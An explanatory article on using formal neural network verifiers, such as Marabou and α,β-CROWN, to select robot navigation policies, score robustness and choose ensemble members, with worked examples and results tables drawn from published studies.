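# Using formal verification to select and simplify neural networks

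## What a neural network verifier checks, and how networks are usually chosen

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a statement about a trained network's behaviour holds for every input in some region. Ordinary testing, by contrast, checks only a finite list of inputs. Early work on verifiers aimed at safety certification. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved, among other things, that a prototype collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

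Training is partly random because the starting weights and the order of the examples depend on a number called the seed. Ten training runs with different seeds therefore give ten different networks, even on the same data. Somebody then has to decide which network to deploy, and perhaps which ones to combine into an ensemble (several networks whose outputs feed one decision) or which neurons to delete to make a network smaller. A verifier can also inform these decisions. How much it can help depends on exactly what it checks, which a network with two inputs can illustrate.

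### A network small enough to do by hand

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and usually applies a simple function to the result. In most verification work that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off when its input is negative.

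Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use a running example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two ReLU neurons and one output:

- a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)
- b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0)
- y = −a − b

Feed in x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1. The two sums are 1 and −1, so a = 1, b = 0 and y = −1. With both inputs at −1 the sums are −2 and 2, so a = 0, b = 2 and y = −2. (The network computes minus the absolute value of x₁ + x₂, but a verifier's procedure makes no use of that.)

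A verification query has three parts: the network, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. The verifier looks for an input that meets P and whose output meets Q. It returns SAT, for "satisfiable", if it finds such an input and UNSAT if none exists. A timeout means that it reached the time limit without determining either. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) explains that Q usually describes unwanted behaviour, in which case SAT is the undesirable result.

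Let P require both inputs to lie between −2 and 2, and let Q be y ≤ −3. The input (2, 2) gives a = 4, b = 0 and y = −4, which satisfies Q. The answer is therefore SAT, with (2, 2) as the counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network once.

If Q is changed to y ≤ −5, running the network on a single input cannot settle the query. The quickest method is to push ranges through the network. Each sum lies between −4 and 4, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 4, and y is at least −8. This bound is correct but too loose to rule out y ≤ −5, because it allows a and b to equal 4 at the same time, which never happens. Splitting into two cases gives a tighter bound. If x₁ + x₂ is zero or more, then b = 0 and y = −(x₁ + x₂), which is at least −4. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, then a = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least −4. So y stays above −5 on the entire square, and the answer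 is UNSAT.

A verifier is sound if its SAT and UNSAT answers are always right. It is complete if, given enough time, it reaches one of those answers on every query. Pushing ranges through the network is sound but incomplete, as the −8 shows. A gradient attack, which follows the network's slope towards a harmful output, can find a counterexample but can never prove that none exists.

### Why the general problem is hard

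One split was enough above because whenever one of the two ReLUs is on, the other is off. In general, each ReLU may be on or off independently, so n undecided ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ cases. Within each case the network is linear and the query becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, but there can be too many cases to solve one by one. Each of the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases.

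No known method avoids this in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems with no known algorithm that is fast on every instance. Their argument turns logic formulas into networks. Each formula has n clauses, and each clause requires at least one of three true-or-false values, q₁, q₂ and q₃, to be true. If true is 1 and false is 0, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 when a clause holds and 0 when it fails, and it needs only one ReLU. The network adds up the n results, and the verifier checks whether the total can equal n, which happens only if all the clauses can hold at once. A verifier that answered every such query quickly could therefore also quickly determine whether any such formula can be satisfied.

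Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the original proof. One half of that proof relied on guessing a bad input and running the network on it, without showing that a bad input of manageable length exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the on/off pattern of the ReLUs and solve the resulting linear program. The other half needed more care with inputs between 0 and 1. They also show that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed cap. The running time therefore depends much more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on depth.

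Complete verifiers therefore try to split as little as possible. Bunel and colleagues showed that many of them follow one scheme, called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds on the output, discards the case if the bounds already rule out Q, and otherwise splits a ReLU and repeats on each half. Better bounds mean fewer splits, and a common way to get bounds is to replace an undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it. In the toy network, the upper lines are a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − s)/2, where s = x₁ + x₂. They add up to 4, so y ≥ −4 follows without any split.

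Much of the work in this field uses two tools, Marabou and α,β-CROWN. Marabou, which Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe in *Marabou 2.0*, tightens its bounds layer by layer every time the search enters a new case and feeds them back into the search. α,β-CROWN uses a graphics processor to carry linear bounds backwards from the output to the inputs. The α stands for adjustable slopes in those bounds, and the β for multipliers that carry the information from each split, such as "x₁ + x₂ is at least zero", into the bounds for the whole network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN* that earlier fast methods lost that information and so kept splitting cases they could have closed. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN took first place in the latest annual competition.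 It solved 3,164 queries in the main track, 1,982 of them UNSAT.

A soundness proof covers a verifier's algorithm, but the program that implements it can still have bugs and rounding errors. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for these with 26 networks trained to contain planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks have trouble finding. Any verifier that answers UNSAT on a query with a planted counterexample is wrong, and the benchmark exposed real bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and a third tool, NeuralSAT. The 2026 competition deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one. Even so, the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, against one from α,β-CROWN. A SAT answer is easy to check by running the network. An UNSAT answer is harder to check, so Marabou can optionally write out a proof for a separate checker, though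 only with some of its features switched on. Without such a proof, an UNSAT answer from a good tool is very strong evidence, but not proof, that no counterexample exists.

### From single queries to a score

The most common query in the field is whether a small change to an input can change a classifier's label. The ε-ball around an input contains every input that differs from it by at most ε in each coordinate. For an image, this means each pixel value can change by up to ε, independently of the others. A classifier is locally robust at an input if it assigns the same label to every input in the ε-ball.

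The toy network can also be used as a classifier that labels an input "near" when y is above −1.5 and "far" otherwise. At (0.5, 0.5) the output is −1, so the label is "near". With ε = 0.2, the sum x₁ + x₂ can reach at most 1.4, so the label stays the same and the query "does the label change?" is UNSAT. With ε = 0.3, the sum can reach 1.6, and the same query is SAT.

Repeating the query over many inputs gives a score, but two such scores are easily confused. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network labels correctly throughout their ε-balls. It is a property of the network and is often unknown. Certified robustness is the share of tested inputs for which a verifier proved, within its time limit, that the label cannot change. It also depends on the verifier, the hardware and the time limit, because an input that times out counts as not certified. For example, *On the Extreme Variance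 of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) tested 100 inputs per network and allowed five minutes for each.

The gap between the two can be large enough to change a ranking. Ladner and Kaulen's competition report includes two classifiers, one a wider version of the other, for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images, at ε = 2/255. Here, "certified accuracy" also requires the predicted label to be correct.

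| Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |

The last column also counts the inputs on which the verifier timed out, since the network might be robust on any of them. The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wider one may well have higher robust accuracy and simply be harder to verify. Choosing networks by certified accuracy therefore partly favors those that are easier for the verifier to handle.

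### Choosing by measured accuracy

Most people who train networks never run a verifier. They train several candidates with different seeds or settings, measure each one's accuracy on held-out data (examples not used in training), and keep only the most accurate one.

Each accuracy test takes a single run of the network, so the method works on networks of any size, including those far too large for any complete verifier. It also needs no P or Q. Nobody can write a formula for "contains a pedestrian", but people can label photographs, and an accuracy test requires only labels. The result also has a known margin of error. On 10,000 independent test inputs, a measured accuracy of 99% has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of testing as a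 kind of contract that covers average performance on future data from the same source as the training data. For many products, that average performance is most of what the buyer wants to know.

Accuracy is less useful than it seems, though, for choosing between networks that differ only in their random seed. Le and Cao cite Picard's 2021 experiments, in which the accuracy of one image network trained with 50 different seeds varied by only half a percentage point from worst to best. They also cite Jordan's 2023 finding that networks with better scores on one test set did no better, on average, on a second. Choosing the top scorer from such a group is therefore close to choosing at random, which would do no harm if the networks were interchangeable.

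Networks that are equally accurate on held-out data often behave differently on other tests. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed, checked that they scored alike on ordinary held-out data, and then gave them stress tests, which are inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. They did this for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In every area, some networks held up on the stress tests and others didn't, and held-out accuracy did not predict which. If the stress tests were merely harder, all the networks should have got worse by the same amount. Certified robustness can vary even more. Le and Cao trained ten networks on handwritten digits, all of them about 99.4% accurate or better, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007 their certified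 robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Some of that spread may reflect how easily each network verifies, but timeouts alone are unlikely to explain a spread that wide.

An accuracy test can miss failures on rare inputs. If a controller makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test inputs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence. For a controller that makes ten decisions a second under the same conditions, that rate would mean roughly ten failures an hour. More test data can lower this bound, but only slowly and never to zero.

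The other gap is inputs unlike the test data. The margin of error doesn't apply to them, because it assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the test data. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan et al., 2024) gives three reasons why a trained network may fail on new inputs: they come from a different source, they are corner cases too improbable to appear in finite data, or the network has overfitted its training data. Held-out data is good at catching overfitting but often misses the other two problems.

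Researchers disagree about how well accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, accuracy on familiar data is not a reliable guide for choosing a model, but acknowledges that other researchers have suggested the opposite. Both could be right about different cases, since this accuracy may well separate models that are good on new data from bad ones and still help very little in choosing among candidates that all score the same. The same paper notes that collecting a second, more unusual test set may not solve the problem, because a model can do well on that by accident too.

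Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained a large number of policies (networks that choose a controller's next action from its current observation) to steer a small wheeled robot to a target. They kept the 780 that reached a success rate of at least 96% during training. The success rates gave no reason to prefer one of these policies over another. A verification query can check directly whether any of them would drive straight into an obstacle with a clear path beside it.

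## Rejecting controllers that can break a stated rule

The strictest way to choose networks with a verifier is to write down a rule and discard every candidate that breaks it on even one input, no matter how rare that input is or how well the candidate did in testing.

There is a good case for being this strict with controllers. A robot makes decisions all day, so an input that comes up once in 100,000 decisions will come up sooner or later. Training another candidate is often easy, so rejecting a good one does little harm compared with keeping a bad one. Success in training is also weak evidence that a policy follows any particular rule. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, point out that reward functions and demonstrations come with no guarantee. A policy can collect a high reward in ways its designers didn't intend,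 or overfit the examples it learned from.

Amir and colleagues applied this strict test to their 780 robot policies, all of which had succeeded at least 96% of the time in training.

### From rules to queries

The robot is a Turtlebot, a small wheeled platform that has to reach a target without a map. Its network has nine inputs. Seven are distances to the nearest obstacle, which a laser sensor measures in directions 30° apart, from far left to far right. The other two are the angle and distance to the target. The network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and three outputs, which score the actions FORWARD, LEFT and RIGHT. The robot takes the action with the highest score. This network is very small, even by the standards of verification.

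Three of the six rules concern collisions, and each covers a single decision. In the forward rule, the input condition P holds when an obstacle is so close ahead that one step forward would hit it, but the robot can still turn safely. The output condition Q holds when FORWARD gets the highest score. A SAT result means that the policy can drive into an obstacle it could have avoided. The other two rules apply the same check to turning left or right into an obstacle on that side.

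Q counts a violation only if the forbidden action outscores the others by more than a set margin. An UNSAT answer therefore doesn't rule out the policy choosing that action when its scores are nearly tied.

The other three rules concern loops, which take more than one decision. A verifier given only the network can't determine what the robot will observe after it moves, so someone has to specify how a move changes the robot's observations. Here the geometry is enough, because a turn is 30°, the same as the spacing between the laser directions. When the robot turns left on the spot, an obstacle that was 90° to its left is now 60° to its left. Six of the seven new readings are therefore old readings shifted by one place, and only the far-left reading is new. The angle to the target changes by 30° and the distance stays the same.

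To check for a left-right loop, the query contains two copies of the network. The first copy receives seven readings and the second receives the shifted ones. Q requires the first copy to choose LEFT and the second to choose RIGHT. After those two moves the robot is back where it started, with the same readings. Because the policy has no memory, it will repeat the two moves forever, so checking two steps is enough to establish an endless failure.

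A full turn works the same way but takes twelve steps of 30°. The query contains twelve copies of the network, and each takes as input seven neighbouring readings out of the twelve around the circle. If every copy chooses LEFT, the robot spins forever. The sixth rule is the same for RIGHT. These queries involve 384 hidden neurons, against 32 for a collision query, so they are far harder to settle. They also assume that every turn is exactly 30° and that nothing else moves, so a small wheel slip could break a real robot out of a loop that would be permanent under those assumptions.

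### What survived

Amir and colleagues trained 260 policies with each of three algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the future reward of each action, while Reinforce and PPO adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. Each cell in the table gives the number of policies that the verifier found to violate the rule, followed by the number that it proved to obey the rule. Where the two add up to less than 260, the remaining queries ended without an answer.

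| Rule | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | 248 / 12 | 254 / 6 | 197 / 63 |
| Left collision | 259 / 1 | 255 / 5 | 196 / 64 |
| Right collision | 258 / 2 | 252 / 8 | 207 / 53 |
| Left-right loop | 260 / 0 | 260 / 0 | 256 / 3 |
| Full left turn | 56 / 77 | 5 / 185 | 26 / 198 |
| Full right turn | 56 / 61 | 120 / 97 | 26 / 202 |

In total, 752 policies violated at least one collision rule. Another 26 satisfied all three collision rules but violated a loop rule. That makes 778 rejections and leaves two policies.

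The rule against left-right loops was violated by far the most often, by 776 policies. This may be due as much to the controllers' design as to their training. A controller without memory has no record of having just turned left, so its inputs give no indication that it shouldn't turn straight back.

PPO did much better on collisions than DDQN and Reinforce, although all three groups had passed the same 96% threshold. The verifier proved the forward rule for 63 PPO policies, 12 DDQN policies and 6 Reinforce policies. Even if nearly all of these policies are rejected, the results suggest which algorithm to use for the next batch. But they cover only one task, and different training settings might change the order.

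Both survivors must be PPO policies, since every DDQN and Reinforce policy failed the left-right rule. Amir and colleagues don't say whether the verifier proved all six rules for them. The verifier resolved every collision query, so both survivors have proofs for those three rules, up to the margin. But among the PPO policies, 36 queries about full left turns, 32 about full right turns and one about the left-right loop ended undecided, so one or both survivors may have passed a loop rule only because the verifier found no violation before it stopped. Under the strict view, a candidate should need UNSAT on every rule, and a timeout should count as a failure.

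### Caution, further training and the real robot

A policy can obey every collision rule and still take long detours or never reach the target, because it turns away from obstacles that are far off. Amir and colleagues therefore also measured "bravery", which is how close an obstacle ahead can be before the policy stops driving forward.

A verifier returns only yes or no, so finding the smallest obstacle distance at which a policy can drive forward takes a binary search. The first query checks whether the policy can choose FORWARD with an obstacle at the middle of the possible range. If it can, the threshold is at that distance or nearer, and otherwise it is further away. Each query halves the range, so ten queries narrow one metre to about a millimetre. One policy would still drive forward with an obstacle 0.42 metres ahead, while another needed 0.88 metres. A buyer can use these distances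 to choose between policies, though which is better depends on the building and on what a scrape would cost.

The study also found that further training can undo a property that a policy had learned. Policies switched between keeping a rule and violating it, with 21 switches for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in a simple grid world. Between snapshots taken 20 episodes apart late in training, the regions of unsafe inputs moved, sometimes a long way, even though all the snapshots performed about equally well. A proof applies only to the network that was checked, so anyone who retrains a controller has to run the queries again.

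Amir and colleagues also ran rejected policies on a physical Turtlebot and saw the faults that the verifier had found. This matters because a counterexample could have been a combination of readings that no real room produces. The trials confirm that the rejected policies were faulty, but they don't show that the two remaining policies are safe, which would need separate tests.

### When nearly every candidate fails

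The filter rejected 778 of the 780 policies (99.7%) but did not rank them. It treats a policy that fails in one odd corner of the input space the same as one that fails across half of it. One more rule might have eliminated the remaining two as well, leaving no indication of which policy came closest to passing.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) raise this objection themselves in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* and respond by measuring how much of the input region is unsafe. They define the violation rate as the size of the set of inputs that meet both P and Q, divided by the size of the set that meets P.

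The two-input network from the previous section outputs −|x₁ + x₂|, with both inputs between −2 and 2. The queries y ≤ −3 and y ≤ −3.9 are both SAT. The inputs that satisfy the first fill two triangles in opposite corners of the input square, each with an area of 0.5. The square has an area of 16, so the violation rate is 6.25%. For the second query, each triangle has an area of only 0.005, and the rate is 0.0625%. A yes-or-no filter treats the two cases alike, although the first unsafe region is a hundred times larger than the second.

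An ordinary verifier can compute this rate if it runs enough times. The algorithm first checks whether any input in the region violates the rule. If none does, the region counts as 0% unsafe. Otherwise it checks whether any input satisfies the rule, and if none does, the region counts as 100% unsafe. If the region contains both kinds of input, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the process on each part. In the toy example with y ≤ −3, the quarter of the square where x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative is entirely safe, while the small box where both inputs lie between 1.5 and 2 is entirely unsafe. Boxes that straddle the slanted edge of a triangle stay mixed however small they get, so the method has to stop at some smallest step, such as 0.01.

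All this cutting takes a lot of computation. Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic formula, when even finding one is hard. Their exact method took between three and four hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

CountingProVe is an approximate method that estimates how many inputs in a region violate the rule. It samples some violating inputs, cuts the region so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining region is small enough for an exact count, then multiplies that count by 2ˢ, where s is the number of cuts. The estimate can be far off if the cuts split the violations unevenly, but it is right on average because each violating input has a 1/2ˢ chance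 of remaining after all the cuts.

To get a guarantee from estimates that are correct on average, the method divides each one by 2^β, where β is a small safety factor. The expected result is then the true rate divided by 2^β. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can exceed its average by a given factor, so one run gives too high a value with probability at most 1/2^β. The method takes the lowest of t independent runs, which is too high only if all of them are, and the probability of that is at most 1/2^(βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 1/2⁷, or about 0.8%. The lowest value serves as a lower bound on the violation rate, and running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives an upper bound.

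Marzari and colleagues tried the method on five of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, all of which violate the same rule. Each network took about four hours.

| Network | Violation rate lies between |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.45% and 5.01% |
| 2.3 | 1.23% and 4.21% |
| 2.4 | 0.74% and 3.43% |
| 2.5 | 1.67% and 4.10% |
| 2.7 | 2.35% and 5.22% |

The paper gives model selection as a reason for counting, but these results don't show which network has the lowest rate. All five intervals include every value from 2.35% to 3.43%, so the networks could all have the same rate. Corsi and colleagues add that CountingProVe gives poor estimates when the rate is below roughly 1%, which is a weakness for choosing networks because the best candidates have low rates.

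Newer methods are much faster. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares several that map the unsafe region instead of only estimating its size. On one aircraft benchmark, the exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, which encloses the region between linear bounds, covered 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds. ε-ProVe covered 90.5% in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%. At those speeds, 780 networks of that size would take about eight minutes with ε-ProVe and 57 days with the exact method. However, ε-ProVe's guarantee is only probabilistic. The user picks a confidence level and a tolerance, and the method guarantees with that confidence that the share of unsafe inputs in the boxes it labels safe stays within the tolerance (*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, 2023). That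 is enough to rank candidates, but a candidate that must never break the rule still needs an UNSAT answer.

### Whether the share of unsafe inputs ranks policies well

Corsi and colleagues computed such shares for five navigation policies that differed only in their seed. They then started the simulated robot from situations close to the unsafe inputs and counted collisions.

| Seed | Success rate | Collision rate | Share of unsafe inputs | Collision rate near unsafe inputs |
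|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2% | 1.4% | 23% |
| 1 | 94% | 1% | 1.9% | 17% |
| 2 | 94% | 2% | 2.8% | 21% |
| 3 | 98% | 1% | 2.1% | 20% |
| 4 | 95% | 1% | 0.8% | 19% |

The strict filter would reject all five policies, but this approach ranks them. Selecting by success rate would favor seed 3, which has the second-largest share of unsafe inputs, more than twice seed 4's share. The unsafe inputs are a real danger, since collisions become roughly ten or more times as frequent near them. They are also specific to each network. When Corsi and colleagues started the other four policies near seed 0's unsafe inputs, collision rates stayed between 1% and 3%.

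The collisions in the last column don't follow this ranking. Seed 0 has the second-lowest violation rate but the most collisions near its unsafe inputs. In a second batch of four policies, trained with another algorithm, the two measures did rise together. Nine policies are too few to settle whether the violation rate predicts collisions, but there is reason to doubt it because the rate weights every input in the region equally, while a robot meets some inputs more often than others. A small unsafe region that the robot enters at every doorway can therefore cause more collisions than a large one it never enters.

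One remedy is to check only the situations that the robot gets into. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, did this for seven training methods with five seeds each. For every state along the recorded routes, they computed guaranteed bounds on the actions that the policy could choose if each input were off by up to 0.01. They then simulated nine actions within those bounds and called the state safe if none led to a collision. The bounds are proved, but the collision check covers only a sample of the possible actions, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

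The paper's own training method, VIA, had the highest verification score, with 99.1% of states safe, and the fewest collisions, in 1.7% of runs. Ranking by average cost, the usual measure of how often a robot gets too close to obstacles, would have put a method called RCPO ahead of VIA, although RCPO collided in 4.0% of runs. The verification score therefore ranked these two methods better. But it ranked TD3, which trains with no safety constraint, second. TD3 had 98.4% of states safe, against 97.4% for RCPO, but collided in 15.0% of runs.

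The likely cause is averaging. Most states along a route are far from any obstacle, and nearly all of these are safe under any policy, so the few dangerous states barely change the overall score. On the routes that ended in a collision, the score ranked the two policies correctly, with 91.7% of states safe for RCPO and 85.2% for TD3. A verification-based score that averages over enough easy cases can hide rare failures, just as a success rate can.

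*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates what policies with memory do over many steps, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know. It estimates the share of possible histories after which the policy picks an action that eventually leads to a collision. For navigation policies that had all done well in training, the share was about 1% on a 4 × 4 grid, 13% on an 8 × 8 grid and below 1% on a 16 × 16 grid.

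*VESPA* (2026) divides the possible starting positions into small regions and counts those from which a verifier can prove the whole episode safe. Its policies are decision trees, not neural networks, and the method needs a model of how the environment responds to each action. On one control task, the policies were provably safe from 55.7% of the starting regions on average, with a standard deviation of 18.2 percentage points. Because the policies varied so much, training several and keeping the one with the highest percentage could greatly increase the share of regions proven safe, even if none would pass a strict filter.

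## Choosing ensemble members that rarely err together

A developer with ten imperfect networks can combine several of them into an ensemble instead of picking one. The ensemble usually averages the scores its members give each label and chooses the label with the highest average.

An ensemble helps more when its members make different mistakes. Suppose five networks each mislabel 10% of inputs and the ensemble goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, three or more networks are wrong on only about 0.9% of inputs. If all five fail on the same inputs, the ensemble also fails on 10% and takes five times as much computation to run as one network.

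We can simply count how often two networks are wrong together on ordinary test images, but we need a verifier to check every slightly altered image in an ε-ball for joint errors. In principle, the verifier could check the whole ensemble at once if we combine the members into one large network that gives them all the same input and averages their outputs in an extra layer.

Verifying a whole ensemble at once can take too long, even when its networks are small. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (Amir, Zelazny and colleagues, 2022) used networks with only 30 ReLUs each. Five of them together have 150 ReLUs, which allow up to 2¹⁵⁰ (about 10⁴⁵) on/off combinations, and 35% of the whole-ensemble queries on handwritten digits timed out after 24 hours. Choosing five networks out of ten also requires comparing 252 possible ensembles. Checking each one on 200 images at four values of ε would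 take 201,600 queries. If 35% of those timed out too, the timeouts alone would take about 190 years of machine time.

Amir and colleagues therefore verify the networks two at a time. Ten networks form only 45 pairs, and a query about two of these small networks typically takes a few seconds.

### Searching for an input that fools two networks

The search starts from agreement points, which are inputs that all the networks give the same label. Amir and colleagues use only those where that label is correct. These are easy inputs, so a small change that makes two networks wrong at once points to a weakness they share. These points also allow a fair comparison between pairs, since no network mislabels them before the change.

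Two networks have a mutual error at an agreement point if the ε-ball around it contains an input that both mislabel. Their wrong labels can differ. For example, one network might classify an altered 9 as a 2 while the other classifies it as a 7.

Checking each network separately would not show whether they err together. The toy classifier from the first section labels the input (0.5, 0.5) "near", but with ε = 0.3 the input can change to (0.8, 0.8), which it labels "far". Suppose a second classifier labels an input "near" whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5. It mislabels (0.2, 0.2) as "far". Neither classifier is robust at (0.5, 0.5), but they have no mutual error there, because the first fails only when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5 and the second only when it is at most 0.5.

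The query therefore contains both networks, with one shared input. The input condition P keeps every coordinate within ε of the agreement point. The output condition Q requires that, in each network, some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. A SAT answer comes with an altered image that fools both networks. (A gradient attack could run the same search faster, but it misses many mutual errors.)

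### From pairs to a score for each network

The mutual error score of two networks is the share of agreement points at which they have a mutual error. With m agreement points,

ME(Nᵢ, Nⱼ) = (number of ε-balls in which Nᵢ and Nⱼ have a mutual error) / m

The uniqueness score of a network in an ensemble of k members is one minus its average mutual error score with the others:

US(Nᵢ) = 1 − (sum of ME(Nᵢ, Nⱼ) over the other members) / (k − 1)

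A network scores 100% if it never errs together with another member, and 0% if it shares an error with every other member at every agreement point.

For the digit experiment, Amir and colleagues used 200 agreement points and ensembles of five, so each network took part in 4 × 200 = 800 queries at each value of ε. For network N2 at ε = 0.02, 93 of the 800 answers were SAT. Its uniqueness score is 1 − 93/800, or 88.4%. The full results for that ensemble at ε = 0.02 were:

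| Network | SAT | UNSAT | Timeout | Uniqueness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 74 | 726 | 0 | 90.8% |
| N2 | 93 | 707 | 0 | 88.4% |
| N3 | 75 | 724 | 1 | 90.6% |
| N4 | 63 | 736 | 1 | 92.1% |
| N5 | 91 | 709 | 0 | 88.6% |

The formula treats a timeout as if the pair had no mutual error, so a network can look unique partly because it is hard to verify. This hardly matters at ε = 0.02, but it does at ε = 0.06, where N5 has both the highest score of the five (14.3%) and the most timeouts (43). If all the timeouts were mutual errors, N5 would drop to 8.9% and third place.

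### Swapping out the weakest member

The selection procedure is a simple loop:

1. Train n networks, collect the agreement points and start with any k of the networks.
2. Compute every member's uniqueness score and find a member with a low one.
3. Try each network outside the ensemble in that member's place, and compute the newcomer's score against the members that remain.
4. If the best newcomer scores higher than the member it would replace, make the swap and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

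The loop must end because every swap lowers the ensemble's total number of mutual errors by at least one, and that total can't fall below zero. In the table above, the SAT counts add up to 396. This sum counts each mutual error twice, once for each network in the pair, so the ensemble has 198 mutual errors. Removing N2 takes away 93 of them. Its replacement, N9, has 17 mutual errors with the remaining four members, which brings the total to 122.

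However, the loop may end at a mediocre ensemble because it changes only one member at a time. For example, it might be choosing two of four networks, A to D. A and B share 10 errors, C and D share none, and every other pair shares 20. If the loop starts with A and B, any single swap raises the number of shared errors to 20, so it stops and never reaches C and D.

After one swap, the ensemble of digit networks still had 122 mutual errors at ε = 0.02, while the five networks that started outside it, N6 to N10, had only 47 among themselves. Amir and colleagues ran the queries for all 45 pairs, so they could have found the lowest total among all 252 possible ensembles by adding up the pair counts, but they report no such comparison. They also did not measure how the chosen ensembles rank among the 252 in robust accuracy, which would have taken far more computation. The experiments can therefore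 show that a swap improved an ensemble, but not that it led to the best one or close to it.

### Ten digit networks and ten clothing networks

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Amir and colleagues trained ten networks with the same architecture, all between 96.29% and 96.57% accurate, and split them arbitrarily into two ensembles, N1 to N5 and N6 to N10. All 200 agreement points were images of the digit 0, the label on which the networks were most accurate. With six values of ε, from 0.01 to 0.06, each ensemble needed 12,000 pair queries. They ran the Marabou verifier with a two-hour limit per query, and about 1% of the pair queries timed out.

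In the first ensemble, N2 and N5 had the lowest uniqueness scores at ε = 0.02, although N2 was the most accurate of the five members. Amir and colleagues replaced each in turn with N9, creating two new ensembles. They then did the reverse with the second original ensemble, replacing its two most unique members, N9 and N10, one at a time with N4, which had a lower score than either.

To test whether the swaps mattered beyond the chosen images of zeros, the study verified each complete ensemble on 200 random test images with all kinds of labels. For ε between 0.02 and 0.05, both improved ensembles had clearly higher robust accuracy than the original, and both worsened ones had clearly lower robust accuracy. (The study plots these results in bar charts without giving exact figures.) At 0.01 nearly every ensemble was robust on almost all images, and at 0.06 on almost none. The swaps changed ordinary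 accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The gains extended to digits other than 0. The verifier proved the new ensembles robust in almost every case where it had proved the original robust, so the swaps added robust images while losing few.

The second experiment used Fashion-MNIST, which has the same image format but shows ten types of clothing and is harder to classify. The ten networks, N11 to N20, were 87.05% to 87.53% accurate, and the agreement points were images of coats. In the ensemble N16 to N20, Amir and colleagues replaced N20 with N15, recomputed the scores, and then replaced N16 with N12. Robust accuracy rose after each swap. Two reverse swaps, N18 for N13 and then N17 for N11, each lowered it.

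The one exception was at ε = 0.04, where the ensemble with N15 had lower measured robust accuracy than the original. Amir and colleagues attribute this to timeouts. Timeouts also affect the other comparisons, so some of the measured gains could come from ensembles being easier to verify rather than more robust.

Even so, all eight modified ensembles moved in the predicted direction overall. That would be surprising if the scores were noise, though the ensembles share many members and come from only two batches of ten networks, so their results are not independent.

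The experiments are a weaker test of small differences in score. Against the four members left after removing N2, all five outside candidates scored between 94.4% and 97.9% at ε = 0.02, well above N2's 88.4%, so any of them might have improved the ensemble. Similarly, in the reverse swap, N4 had the highest score of the five candidates for N10's place, not the lowest, at four of the six values of ε. Adding N4 still lowered robustness, so a large gap in scores seems to matter, but the experiments did not test whether a gap of one or two points does.

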